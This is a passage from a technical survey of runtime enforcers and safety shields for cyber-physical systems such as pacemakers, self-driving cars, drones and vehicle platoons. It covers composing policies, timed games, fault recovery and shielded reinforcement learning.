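The added times are more informative than the percentages, which depend mainly on how long the computer takes to simulate the heart, a task a real pacemaker doesn't have. Each rule adds less than a microsecond, which is negligible in a 1 ms tick and even more so in a 100 ms driving tick. With the complex heart, enforcing two rules together added about twice as much time as the sum of enforcing each separately, and the generated code grew from 32 lines for each rule to 96 for both.

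The longest reaction time the researchers measured without an enforcer was 583 µs, and adding an enforcer mostly changed this by less than about 0.5%. They estimated the value from many random simulations because they treated the heart and pacemaker as black boxes. These simulations can miss a rare slow tick, so the estimate is not a proven upper bound. They used 1 ms in their timing analysis, which leaves some room for error.

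These experiments are good evidence that the enforcer needs little computation. They give much less information about how well it protects a patient, because Pinisetty and colleagues don't report how often the enforcers intervened or what happened when they did. One of the rules also raises the problem of edited inputs. It requires a minimum interval between ventricular beats, whether natural or paced, but no pacing command can undo a natural beat that comes too early. If the enforcer applied the rule literally, it would delete that beat from the pacemaker's input, and the pacemaker would time its next pulse from the wrong beat.

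### From pacemakers to vehicles and drones

Pinisetty and Roop turned to self-driving vehicles in *Formal Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shankar, Ujwal V. R and colleagues, 2020), a six-page workshop paper. The following year, Pearce and colleagues wrote VDTA policies for a small racing car steered by a neural network. One policy compares the commanded acceleration with the minimum deceleration needed to avoid hitting the object ahead, calculated from the object's distance and the car's speed. In the 2017 design, the enforcer would edit a command that violated the policy. Pearce and colleagues instead use their policies to decide which group of controllers may drive the car.

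Later work on drones has concentrated on security. New attacks keep appearing after a system is in use, so Panda, Baird and colleagues (2023) developed enforcers that let engineers add policies as patches. *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems* illustrates their approach with a swarm of drones.

An attacker can use the same mechanism. In *Runtime Interchange of Enforcers for Adaptive Attacks*, Baird, Pearce and colleagues (2022) placed enforcers with hostile policies between a simulated delivery drone and its base station. These enforcers blocked, inserted or changed messages to test how the drone coped. An enforcer in a car has access to every sensor reading and command it checks. Anyone who can replace its policy can control the car through it, so the policy needs at least as much protection as the driving software.

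Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues enforce driving rules with abstract state machines instead of timed automata in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. Abstract state machines describe a system by rules for updating its state.

Sarwar and colleagues note that existing frameworks that can edit commands within a tick handle only untimed and discrete-time specifications. Such an enforcer can correct a command at tick 5 or tick 6 but cannot act between them. Their own enforcer edits commands at each tick and can also insert events between ticks.

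## Enforcing several rules, and several vehicles, at once

A car needs rules besides the braking policy, and rules that work well alone can contradict each other. An engineer can merge the automata of several policies into one, called their product, and run the single-policy algorithm on it.

### The product of two policies

A second policy for the running example forbids braking while the car behind is too close. Its input $R$ is 1 when that car is within a threshold distance. The automaton has no clock and two locations, Free (accepting) and a trap. An event with $R=1$ and $B=1$ leads to the trap, and every other event leaves the automaton in Free.

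Events are now triples $(O,R,B)$, and each automaton ignores the signals it does not use. In the definition of Pinisetty and colleagues, the product has

$$L=L_1\times L_2,\qquad V=V_1\cup V_2,\qquad F=F_1\times F_2.$$

A location of the product is a pair of locations, one from each automaton, and is accepting only if both members are. The product takes a transition when both automata take one on the same event, so it combines their guards with "and" and performs the resets of both. The two sets of clocks must be disjoint, or one policy could reset the other's deadline. A trace that breaks one rule breaks the combination, so all pairs that contain a trap merge into a single trap. The braking and follower policies give eight pairs, and merging the five that contain a trap leaves (Clear, Free), (Pending, Free), (Braking, Free) and Violated. The product accepts exactly the traces that both policies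 accept and, like them, is deterministic and complete.

Combining policies into one product multiplies their sizes. Five policies with four locations each, one of them a trap, have $4^5=1024$ combinations of locations. Merging all combinations that contain a trap reduces this to $3^5+1=244$. Clock values increase the count further. If each policy has five live situations, like the braking policy, the product has up to $5^5+1=3126$ situations, while five separate tables have 30 in total. With ten such policies, the product has up to almost ten million. The product sizes are upper bounds, since some combinations may be unreachable.

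### When no command satisfies both rules

Each of the two policies is enforceable alone, because braking always satisfies the first and leaving the brake off always satisfies the second. They conflict when the product is in Pending with $x=2$, the last tick at which the controller may start braking, and a follower is too close, so $R=1$. The car then misses the braking deadline if $B=0$ and breaks the follower rule if $B=1$.

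The product still passes the enforceability test, because from every live state an event with $R=0$ and $B=1$ leads to an accepting location. An enforcer that may edit inputs would therefore change $R$ to 0 and brake, deleting the follower from the controller's inputs as it did the lorry in the earlier example. If the engineer makes the inputs read-only, the enforcer has no acceptable event to release.

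Braking earlier does not help either. Once the automaton is in Braking, the brake has to stay on for as long as the obstacle is in view, so a follower who gets close later creates the same conflict. If an obstacle and a close follower are both present for four ticks in a row, no controller can satisfy both rules.

Putting two enforcers in series avoids the product, but the second enforcer, which checks what the first releases, always determines the final output. Their order therefore sets an unstated priority between the rules. Suppose the braking enforcer comes first and the controller leaves the brake off at the deadline. The first enforcer changes $B$ to 1, the second changes it back to 0, and the car keeps moving without braking. The first enforcer's automaton still moves to Braking, because it receives no report of the second edit. The same thing happens at the next tick, and the first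 enforcer's log shows no violation of its policy. In the opposite order, the car brakes and violates the follower rule.

A chain of enforcers can also fail even when some command would satisfy every policy. Suppose the first policy requires either braking or a lane change, and the controller commands neither. Turning on either one changes one bit, so the first enforcer may choose the brake. The second enforcer then removes the brake command, and the car receives neither. An enforcer built from the product automaton would have chosen the lane change.

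### Priorities, weaker rules and checks before deployment

*Combining Symbolic Runtime Enforcers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Andersson, de Niz and Chaki, 2017) considers how to compose several enforcers that may conflict. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2017) give a priority rule for doing so. Let $\mu_i(s)$ be the set of commands that enforcer $i$ permits in state $s$, with enforcer 1 the most important. The rule passes the controller's command if it lies in every $\mu_i(s)$, and otherwise picks a command from their intersection. If the intersection is empty, or if the state has left the region in which one of the enforcers below enforcer 1 can work, the rule drops the lowest-priority enforcer and tries again. It guarantees only that the command lies in $\mu_1(s)$.

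Under this rule, the vehicle brakes at the deadline despite the follower if the braking policy comes first, but not if the follower policy does. Setting a priority makes the outcome predictable, but someone still has to decide whether braking is right.

Dropping policies strictly in order from the lowest priority can also discard one that has nothing to do with the conflict. If a third policy, ranked lowest, requires a turn signal, it is dropped first. The follower policy is dropped next because it still conflicts with the braking policy. The final command has to satisfy only the braking policy, so the vehicle may fail to signal even though signaling conflicted with neither of the other policies.

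With timed automata, the overridden follower policy ends in its trap and cannot leave, so one override would switch the rule off for the rest of the journey. The slides avoid this problem because their $s$ is a physical state, with a position and a separation, and an enforcer takes part again when the state returns to its region. An engineer using automata has to add a way out of the trap, such as a transition to Free once the gap behind has reopened.

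Another remedy is to weaken one of the rules. The follower rule could become "do not brake while a follower is too close, unless an obstacle is in view", which forbids $B=1$ only when $R=1$ and $O=0$. The rules can still conflict, because the braking policy ignores $O$ in Pending. If the detector misses the obstacle at the last permitted tick, the braking policy requires the brake and the follower rule forbids it. Extending the exception to three ticks after the last detection removes this conflict. Alternatively, the follower rule could limit how hard the car brakes. If the limit is 3 m/s², the threshold distance for obstacles rises from 41.3 m to 74.7 m by the earlier calculation, because the car must be able to stop with gentle braking alone.

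A program can check every pair of a live state and an input in the product before deployment, as for a single policy, and this finds the missed-detection case, which is easy to overlook on paper. The original pair of policies has five live states and four combinations of $O$ and $R$, which makes 20 cases. Three have no acceptable output: Pending at $x=2$ with $R=1$, for either value of $O$, and Braking with $O=1$ and $R=1$. The weakened rule leaves one such case, and the extended exception leaves none.

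With 20 policies of this size, the product could have about $10^{14}$ situations, too many to list. Checking the 190 pairs of policies separately takes little computation but misses conflicts that only arise when three rules are combined. For example, a vehicle can satisfy any two of the rules "brake or change lanes", "do not brake" and "do not change lanes", but not all three.

Enforcers can also interfere through the order in which they act. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) describes combining enforcers into a composite automaton, which has a state for every combination of the enforcers' states and interleaves their actions. In its example, two enforcers react to the same event, and the composite can output "stop" then "release" or the reverse, but only the first order enforces the policies correctly. Giving one enforcer priority over another does not always fix this, because a correct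 repair may need actions from both at different points.

### Chains and parallel enforcers

Separate enforcers remain attractive because an engineer can add or replace one without rebuilding the rest. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2021) shows when combined enforcers are equivalent to a single enforcer for all the rules. It studies untimed enforcers that can only hold events back, so the output is always the longest prefix of the input that satisfies the policy.

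Such enforcers can fail when run in series, even if their rules don't conflict. Suppose one rule lets messages leave only in pairs, and another only in threes. After four messages, the first enforcer has released all four, but the second forwards only three, which breaks the first rule. A single enforcer for both rules would hold everything until the sixth message.

The chain does work if the first rule is a safety property. Every prefix of a trace that satisfies a safety property also satisfies it, so the second enforcer can cut the trace at any point without violating the first rule. The chain also works if both rules are co-safety properties, which no later event can violate once they are satisfied.

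Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues also define two ways of running enforcers in parallel on the same input. The first keeps only the part that the two outputs share, and they prove it correct when both rules are safety properties or both are co-safety properties. With the pairs and threes it fails just as the chain does, because after four messages the outputs share only the first three. The second releases new events only when both enforcers would release the whole input so far. It is correct for every pair of regular properties, and in the pairs and threes example it holds all messages until the sixth arrives.

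*Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties* (Shankar and Pinisetty, 2023) shows that even safety properties do not, in general, compose in series once they are expressed as timed automata. One reason is that an enforcer that delays events can change the gaps an earlier enforcer has already approved. Suppose rule 1 requires the gap between two messages to be either at most 2 seconds or at least 5, and rule 2 requires it to be at least 3. If the messages arrive 1 second apart, the first enforcer passes them unchanged and the second stretches the gap to 3 seconds, which breaks rule 1. A single enforcer applying both rules would have stretched the gap to 5 seconds.

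Shankar and Pinisetty identify syntactic criteria that guarantee correct enforcement in series and that an engineer can check on the automata themselves. The example suggests a simple sufficient condition for soundness, which is that the rules set only minimum times and the order of the messages alone determines each automaton's path outside the trap. Lengthening a gap between messages then can never break a rule that was already satisfied, so the output of the chain satisfies every rule, though it may come later than necessary. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ arrive 2 seconds apart. One rule requires 10 seconds from $a$ to $c$, and the next enforcer requires 8 seconds from $a$ to $b$. The first enforcer widens the gap between $b$ and $c$ to 8 seconds, the second widens the gap between $a$ and $b$ to 8 seconds, and $c$ leaves 16 seconds after $a$ instead of 10. The condition excludes brake deadlines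 because they are maximum times.

Shankar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2025) return to untimed rules in *Bounded Compositional Runtime Enforcement* and limit each enforcer's memory. They again look for conditions on the automata under which a chain of enforcers works.

One natural way to run enforcers that edit commands within a tick in parallel is to have each output the set of commands it permits and have a small selector choose from the intersection. The memory needed then grows with the sum of the policies' sizes instead of their product. Measurements of parallel designs are consistent with this. In *Scalable Security Enforcement for Cyber Physical Systems*, Baird, Panda and colleagues (2024) built hardware enforcers for a 3D printer, partly because software enforcers can themselves have security holes. The number of logic elements and registers grew linearly with the number of policies,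 whereas the size of the product grows exponentially, and the circuits could run at higher clock frequencies than chained ones. In their drone-swarm study, Panda and colleagues also found that compile time, compiled size and execution time grew linearly.

But a selector that only intersects sets does not look ahead. In the earlier conflict between the braking policy and the rule against jerky driving, the two sets share a command for three ticks and then share none, whereas the product marks the situation as hopeless at the first of these ticks. It is sensible to analyse the product before deployment, on a workstation that can easily handle a few thousand states, and to run the small separate enforcers in the car.

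### Cars that check each other's plans

When several vehicles each have their own rules, one car's manoeuvre can make another car's rule impossible to satisfy. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) proposes that cars agree on their actions before carrying them out. In an earlier version, a car guessed its next actions and requested permission from the other cars' monitors, so it could propose plans that broke even its own rules. In the 2023 version, each car proposes only plans that fit its own specification, and a central computer, such as a road-side unit, searches for a combination that works for all the cars.

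The model covers one-way traffic on a fixed number of lanes. Each car has a position, a speed, an acceleration and a reservation, which is the space it occupies, including its braking distance. A car may also have a claim, which works like a turn signal and marks the lane it plans to enter. The rules combine a logic for the arrangement of cars with a logic for time. One example requires that when car A is 21 distance units behind car B, the next time the gap is 15 units must be exactly 5 time units later.

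To find its plans, a car translates its specification into an automaton with clocks and then into a region automaton. A region is a set of clock values that the automaton cannot distinguish. For example, if a clock is compared only with 0, 1 and 2, the values 1.3 and 1.8 satisfy the same guards. The clock's infinitely many values fall into six regions: the three whole numbers, the two intervals between them, and everything above 2. With several clocks, a region also records which clock will reach the next whole number first. The regions yield a finite graph that a program can search. Bischopink uses clocks for the time since a condition last held and the time until it next holds, and marks the states from which no continuation can satisfy the specification.

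Enforcement then proceeds as follows:

1. Each car follows the traffic in its region automaton and extracts the paths that could satisfy its specification up to a time limit.
2. It turns each path into a timed sequence of traffic situations and sends these to the road-side unit.
3. The unit combines one sequence from each car and discards contradictory combinations, such as one in which car A both claims and does not claim a lane.
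4. It checks whether the cars can physically drive each remaining combination.
5. If it finds one that works, it sends each car the actions that this car has to execute.

Step 4 is necessary because the region automaton contains no information about engines and brakes. In the rule about cars A and B, both start at speed 4, B holds its speed, and A has to gain 6 distance units in 5 time units. A can do this with a constant acceleration of $2\cdot 6/5^2=0.48$, but it then arrives 2.4 units faster than B and keeps closing in. If A must also hold the gap at 15, it can accelerate at 0.96 for 2.5 time units, brake at 0.96 for another 2.5, and then keep its speed. More demanding rules need more changes of acceleration, and nobody knew how many changes a solver had to try.

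Bischopink states that a single change cannot meet the rule in this example, but a single change with the value 0.48 does. His solution, accelerating at 0.75 for 4 time units and then braking at 6, brings the gap to 15 at time 4, one time unit earlier than the formula allows. The mistake affects only the example, and the question of how many changes to try remains.

This question was one reason why the combined logic was known only to be semi-decidable, meaning that a search finds a solution if one exists but may run forever if none does. The timing logic is decidable, and so is the version of the spatial logic used here, but a schedule that satisfies both may still be impossible to drive. Bischopink's algorithm increases the number of acceleration changes until another one extends neither the time covered nor the range of gaps and speeds the cars can reach. It then decides whether a given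 finite sequence is drivable. The proof is a sketch, and it relies on the claim that once an extra change brings no gain, no later one will. Whether the logic is decidable for infinite runs is still open.

Any plan the unit finds satisfies all the cars' specifications up to the time limit. The unit fails to find a plan only when none exists, and the cars can then still avoid collisions by stopping within their reserved space. The reservations also ensure that a car can brake without being hit by a close follower, since a follower's braking distance must not overlap the car in front.

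The guarantee requires a lot of computation. The region automaton can be exponentially larger than the clock automaton, which can itself be exponentially larger than the specification. If five cars each propose ten plans, the unit has 100,000 combinations to check. Bischopink points out that these checks can run in parallel, whereas a single automaton for all cars would be even larger and would require every car to disclose its full specification. He had no implementation, so nobody knows whether the computation is fast enough for a motorway. The physical model ignores friction, and the method assumes that every car can communicate with the unit, so it cannot plan around a car that does not.

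## Shields computed as games with clocks

The enforceability theorem for editing enforcers can assume that an obstacle will disappear at the right moment, but nobody controls what a car's sensors will report next. Driving therefore needs a stronger condition: for every input, some output must keep the car within the policy, and the same must hold at the next tick. A shield is an enforcer that meets this condition. Software computes it before deployment by solving a game in which the surroundings choose the inputs and the shield chooses the outputs.

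### Safety games and winning regions

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues use games with finitely many states, some of them unsafe. In each round the environment picks an input $x$, the system picks an output $y$, and a function $\delta$ gives the next state. The system wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. A strategy assigns an output to each pair of state and input, and it is winning if a system that follows it wins against every sequence of inputs. The winning region is the set of states from which a winning strategy exists.

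To compute this region, a program starts with the set $W_0$ of all safe states and repeatedly removes those in which some input leaves no good output:

$$W_{i+1}=\{q\in W_i:\ \forall x\ \exists y\ \ \delta(q,x,y)\in W_i\}.$$

The removals stop after finitely many rounds, and the remaining states form the winning region $W$. Computing $W$ takes time at most proportional to the number of states and transitions. The most permissive strategy allows every output that leads back into $W$, so the shield overrides an output only if a violation could become unavoidable after it.

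In the braking policy, only Violated is unsafe. The program removes nothing else because braking is acceptable in every other situation, so the tick-based enforcer for this policy is already a shield. The result changes if the engineer adds the rule against jerky driving, which locks the brake off for five ticks after each release.

| Round | Situations removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pending with $x=2$, brake locked for at least 1 more tick | braking and not braking both break a rule |
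| 2 | Pending with $x=1$, locked for at least 2 more ticks | the next tick leads to a situation removed in round 1 |
| 3 | Pending with $x=0$, locked for at least 3 more ticks | the next tick leads to a situation removed in round 2 |
| 4 | Clear, locked for at least 4 more ticks | an obstacle may appear at the next tick |

Every release locks the brake for five more ticks, so it leads directly to a removed situation. The only winning strategy is to keep the brake on forever after its first use, which satisfies both rules but means the car never moves again. With a lock of three ticks, the shield can allow a release whenever no obstacle is in view at that tick. Solving the game reveals the conflict under the five-tick rule before deployment, whereas the editing enforcer would hide it by deleting obstacles.

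An engineer can also limit jerkiness directly, by limiting acceleration and its rate of change. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields for such limits from a car's successive positions $s_t$. With one time unit per step, the speed is $s_t-s_{t-1}$ and the acceleration is $s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}$. If a car can change its speed by at most one cell per step and has just moved three cells, it must move at least two cells in the next step and at least one in the step after. It will therefore hit a wall three cells ahead, although a car parked in the same place would be safe. A limit on the $k$-th derivative involves $k+1$ successive positions, but Cano and colleagues prove that the shield needs to store only $k$ of them, because the last one is the candidate next position. When a policy limits several derivatives, they solve the game for speed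 first, then for acceleration and so on, and each stage skips the states that earlier stages ruled out.

### Untimed shields and k-stabilisation

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed their shields for hardware that is too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller must never show green to both roads. It must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and for at least one tick before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output in the same tick.

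Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller switches directly to green for the highway. At that tick, the rules allow either red for both roads or another tick of green for the farm road. The shield cannot observe the controller's internal state, so it tracks the states that would follow from each allowed output. It discards a state when a later output contradicts it and counts a second violation only if an output fits none of the remaining states.

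The choice of correction affects how long the shield must intervene. If it keeps the farm road green, it must override the controller again at the next tick, because the highway still cannot turn green without a red phase. If it shows red to both roads, it can accept the controller's next output, which is green for the highway. A shield is $k$-stabilising if it deviates from the controller for at most $k$ consecutive ticks after a violation, including the tick of the violation. The shield can be 1-stabilising by showing red to both roads.

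The synthesis program finds this choice by solving a larger game. The game combines a monitor that tracks the controller's possible states and counts down from $k$ after a violation, a monitor that compares the controller's outputs with the shield's, and the automaton for the rules. A state is unsafe if the shield has broken a rule or has deviated from the controller's outputs outside the recovery period. The program tries $k=1$ first and increases $k$ until it finds a winning strategy. For the traffic lights, this took a fraction of a second, and the resulting circuit had 41 logic gates and 5 latches (one-bit memory elements). However, the bound on the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the rules' product automaton, because the shield tracks sets of states.

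The method assumes that violations are rare. If a second one occurs during recovery, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but need not stay close to the controller's outputs. In a car, the shield could then replace harmless commands for the rest of the journey. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the countdown instead. The braking policy avoids the problem because it has a 1-stabilising shield, which can never enter the fail-safe mode. If the controller keeps failing to brake, each tick counts as a new violation, and the shield corrects it immediately.

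### Building a timed shield

Since a deadline can expire without any event in dense time, Bloem and colleagues include waiting among the possible moves of the game in their 2020 paper on timed systems. The specification is a deterministic timed automaton that accepts every input in every state, and the winning region is a set of pairs of a location and clock values. The construction has six steps:

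1. Build a monitor $M$ from the specification, with an error location for forbidden outputs.
2. Make a copy $M'$ in which every output has a prime, so that *brake* becomes *brake′*. The primed outputs are the commands that the shield sends to the car, and $M'$ checks them against the same rule.
3. Build a control automaton $C$, which produces the primed outputs. It is the only component whose actions the shield can choose.
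4. Compose the three automata into a timed game, $G=M\,|\,M'\,|\,C$.
5. Use UPPAAL TIGA, a program that solves timed games, to find a strategy under which $M'$ never enters its error location. In its query language, this is $\texttt{control: A}\square\ \neg M'.\texttt{ERR}$.
6. Remove from $G$ all actions that the strategy forbids. The remaining network of automata is the shield.

The control automaton $C$ limits when the shield may intervene. Before a fault, the shield can only copy the controller's outputs (pre-fault actions), unless any further delay would leave the winning region, in which case it can also act on its own (last-chance actions). Once the controller commits a fault by producing an output that leaves the winning region, the shield can send any output at any time (post-fault actions). The strategy then selects the safe actions among those that $C$ allows.

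The resulting post-shield sits after the controller and corrects its outputs. It guarantees correctness, meaning that the released trace satisfies the specification whatever the controller does. It also guarantees no unnecessary deviation, meaning that it releases every output unchanged if all of the controller's outputs stay within the winning region and the trace never reaches a last-chance state.

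This second guarantee is weaker than the transparency condition for tick-based enforcers. Within a tick, an enforcer can read the controller's command before deciding whether to change it. In dense time, the command may not have arrived by a last-chance instant, so the shield may act even if the controller was about to brake at that moment. The guarantee also places no limit on the shield after the first fault, so the basic construction never has to return control.

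### The braking policy in dense time

In a dense-time version of the braking policy, every sensor reading produces the input *obstacle* or *clear*, and the controller's outputs are *brake* and *release*. In Clear, an *obstacle* reading resets the clock $x$ and leads to Pending. A *brake* command must follow while $x\leq 0.3$ seconds, and it leads to Braking. A *clear* reading leads from Braking back to Clear but has no effect in Pending. A *release* command in Pending or Braking is a violation, which makes this version slightly stricter than the original.

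The winning region contains Clear and Braking with any clock value. In Pending it contains exactly the states with

$$0\leq x\leq 0.3.$$

At $x=0.3$ the car is still in the winning region, but any further delay would take it outside. This is the only last-chance state, and the shield must send *brake′* at that instant if the controller has not braked. Unlike an enforcer that only delays events, the shield can supply the missing command.

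The deadline must use $\leq$. With the guard $x<0.3$, some time always remains before the deadline, so there is no last-chance state. The shield could then only copy the controller's commands until the deadline had passed, and UPPAAL TIGA would find no strategy. On real hardware, the shield also needs time to react. If it needs up to 20 milliseconds, the engineer should set the deadline in the automaton to 0.28 seconds.

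The dense-time game also exposes the conflict with the rule against jerky driving. Let a second clock $y$ measure the time since the last release, and suppose the brake has to stay off until $y=0.5$. In Pending, the brake becomes available in time only if $0.5-y\leq 0.3-x$, so the winning region shrinks to

$$x\leq 0.3\ \ \text{and}\ \ y-x\geq 0.2.$$

Both clocks advance at the same rate, so $y-x$ stays constant while the car is in Pending. Its value when the warning arrives therefore determines whether the car can satisfy both rules. If the warning arrives within 0.2 seconds of a release, the car cannot avoid violating at least one rule.

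Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, handles last-chance interventions in a similar way. *Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Automata Using Forcible Events* (Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian, 2021) treats the passage of time as uncontrollable unless a forcible event is available to pre-empt it. Its example is a pedestrian in the path of a bus that will reach him after two time units. He needs one time unit to notice the bus and can then jump. Jumping is a forcible event, so the supervisor can require it before the bus arrives. If he needed three time units to notice the bus, no supervisor could save him. In the braking policy, *brake* would be the forcible event that pre-empts time at $x=0.3$.

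Rashidinejad and colleagues also require the supervisor to be nonblocking, which means that the system can always reach one of its marked locations. If the engineer marked the locations in which the car drives with its brake off, this requirement would rule out the useless strategy of never releasing the brake, and the synthesis would find no supervisor for the two conflicting rules.

### Handing control back after a fault

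To return control safely, the shield must establish that the controller's state matches its own again, but it can observe only the controller's outputs. Bloem and colleagues assume in the 2020 paper that the controller makes a single transient error and behaves correctly before and after it. They describe possible errors with fault models, each of which connects two copies of the specification, one for before the error and one for after it, by one faulty transition. Depending on the model, the controller may be in any location after the error, or only in one that a correct output could have led to. It may also have reset a clock at the wrong time, missed a reset or swapped the values of several clocks.

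After a fault, the shield tracks all the fault models in parallel and discards each one that the controller's behaviour contradicts. Recovery is complete when the remaining models all have the same location and clock values as $M'$. A shield guarantees recovery if recovery always completes eventually, and time-bounded recovery if it always completes within $T$ time units. To obtain such a shield, the engineer adds a monitor for each fault model to the game and uses UPPAAL TIGA to find a strategy that meets both the safety and recovery conditions.

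Suppose the controller sends *release* while the car is in Braking, and the shield keeps the brake on. Suppose also that there are two fault models: in the first, the controller is still in Braking, and in the second, it has moved to Clear. If the obstacle stays in view and readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, the next reading moves the second model to Pending. Within another 0.3 seconds, the controller either brakes, which moves the second model to Braking, or fails to brake, which rules that model out. Either way, the shield can return control at most 0.4 seconds after the fault. The comparison between models should ignore $x$ in Braking, where its value has no effect, because a difference there could delay recovery needlessly.

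Some specifications do not allow a recovery guarantee. If an error changes the value of a clock that the system never resets, the clocks of the shield and the controller can never agree again. Covering every possible error of a given type can also take exponentially many fault models, which makes the game too large to solve. A single transient error is a strong assumption for a learned driving system, since a neural network that misjudges a situation may keep misjudging it for as long as the situation lasts.

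### Pre-shields and learning agents

A pre-shield sits before the controller and sends it the set of safe actions to choose from, which can include waiting. The set must contain only safe actions, for correctness, and all of them, so that the shield does not restrict the controller unnecessarily. A pre-shield is simpler to construct than a post-shield, because it needs no primed copy, and the control automaton can produce any output at any time.

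| State | Post-shield, if no fault has occurred | Actions offered by the pre-shield |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | copies every command | *brake*, *release*, wait |
| Pending, $x<0.3$ | copies *brake*, blocks *release* | *brake*, wait |
| Pending, $x=0.3$ | can send *brake′* itself | *brake* |
| Braking | copies *brake*, blocks *release* | *brake*, wait |

A post-shield works with any controller, while a pre-shield needs one that can restrict itself to a given set of actions. Reinforcement learning agents can usually do this. They learn by trying actions and receiving rewards, so without a shield they may have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), Bloem's group, which coined the term "shielding", later applied it to learning agents, with a shield that corrects potentially unsafe actions.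 The tool UPPAAL STRATEGO, which combines the timed-game solver with learning, also limits an agent to safe choices.

### The car platoon experiment

Bloem and colleagues tested timed post-shields on a simulated platoon in which a learning agent controls the cars behind a leader. Each car has a top speed of 20 m/s and accelerates at $-2$, 0 or 2 m/s² in each time unit. The simulation picks the leader's acceleration uniformly at random. The agent is a neural network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. It receives the speeds and gaps and chooses the accelerations of all the following cars together.

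The gaps must stay above 5 metres and below 200 metres. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that is higher for smaller gaps, or $-1$ if a gap is outside the safe range. Each training episode started from random safe positions and speeds and lasted 2,000 time units, unless a gap left the safe range earlier. The researchers trained agents with and without a shield, 20 times for each setting, and compared the average learning curves. They then tested agents with no shield, with a shield only during execution, and with a shield during both training and execution.

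| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Average time before a crash or the end | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield in execution only | Reward, shield in training and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded run ended in a crash. Without a shield, the ten-car platoon crashed in 98% of runs and the two-car platoon in 70%, while the six-car platoon never crashed. The crash rates probably vary so irregularly because the researchers trained a separate agent for each platoon size, and some agents learned better than others. These percentages assume 1,000 test runs. The paper gives both 1,000 and 10,000, but only 1,000 fits the reported times. If 9,987 of 10,000 four-car runs had lasted the full 2,000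 time units, the average would have been at least 1,997, which is higher than the reported average.

Using a shield during execution raised the total reward for two, eight and ten cars, mainly because a crash ends the run and stops the rewards. Per time unit, the unshielded agents always earned more. With two cars, they averaged about 0.66, compared with 0.46 under the shield. Unshielded agents also earned more during training. Bloem and colleagues explain that the agents exploited the leader's random driving. A leader that picks its acceleration at random is very unlikely to reach full speed and then brake continuously to a standstill, but the shield has to keep enough distance for that case.

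The theory predicts the absence of crashes when the simulator behaves like the model used to compute the shield, so the experiment is better evidence of how much shielding hurts performance than of safety on a real road. The times in the table are simulated, and the researchers do not report how long it took to compute or run the shields.

At every platoon size, agents that trained with the shield earned less reward than agents that received it only afterwards. Bloem and colleagues did not explain why and called for more experiments. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues later found the opposite in a cruise-control simulation, in which a car follows another as closely as possible. The average cost was 6,912 with a pre-shield active during training and 11,371 with a shield added only after training, or 10,768 when the researchers also optimised the added shield's choice among safe actions. The type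 of shield used in training may be one reason for the difference. The platoon agents trained with a post-shield, which replaced their unsafe choices, while the cruise-control agent could choose only from safe actions. The tasks and learning methods also differed, so the two experiments cannot settle the question.

### Shields for distances and speeds

UPPAAL TIGA solves timed games exactly, but a clock can only measure time. Distances and speeds follow differential equations, and computing all the states that such a system can reach is undecidable in general. Brorholt and colleagues therefore approximate the game with simulations. They divide the range of distances and speeds into a grid of small cells. For every cell and action, they simulate one control period from several evenly spaced starting points and record the cells in which the simulations end. A cell $c$ remains in the set $S$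 of safe cells if some action leads only to safe cells:

$$\exists a\ \forall c':\quad c\xrightarrow{\ a\ }c'\ \Rightarrow\ c'\in S.$$

The quantifiers are in the opposite order from those in the tick-based game, where the shield reads the input before it picks an output. Here the controller has to choose an acceleration before it can observe how the car ahead behaves during the next period.

For cruise control, the computation on a coarse grid of 190,000 cells classified even the starting state as unsafe, so the grid was useless. A grid of 1.5 million cells gave a usable shield after 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of simulations per cell. The researchers found no crash when they tested this shield with an agent that picked actions at random.

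Simulations can miss a dangerous outcome, so these shields are not proven safe. In another example, a player must hit a ball at the right moments to keep it bouncing. Tests found an unsafe run when the shield was computed from simulations with two starting points per dimension in each cell, but a million test runs found none when there were four. A rigorous alternative based on the reachability tool JuliaReach produced a shield that was safe by construction, but on a finer grid it took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the simulation method.

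*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the Aalborg group built from the method. An engineer writes the model and the safety rule in UPPAAL, and the tool computes the shield automatically. The original method required a fixed control period, but the tool also handles controllers that act at irregular intervals. It can merge neighbouring cells that allow the same actions and store the shield as a decision tree. This reduced the bouncing-ball shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, which makes it much easier to fit on an embedded computer.

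The agent trained under this shield had no failures in 10,000 simulated runs of 120 seconds, so with 99% confidence, the probability of failure per run is at most 0.053%. That bound still allows one failure in about 63 hours of operation, far too many for a car's brakes. Many more test runs can lower the bound, but the result would still be a statistical estimate for the simulated model. For a car, a timed game with a fixed threshold distance gives a proof for the braking policy as written, but perception software has to supply the *obstacle* signal. A grid-based shield, by contrast, can take speed and distance into account directly but has only statistical support.

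### Separate shields for the cars in a platoon

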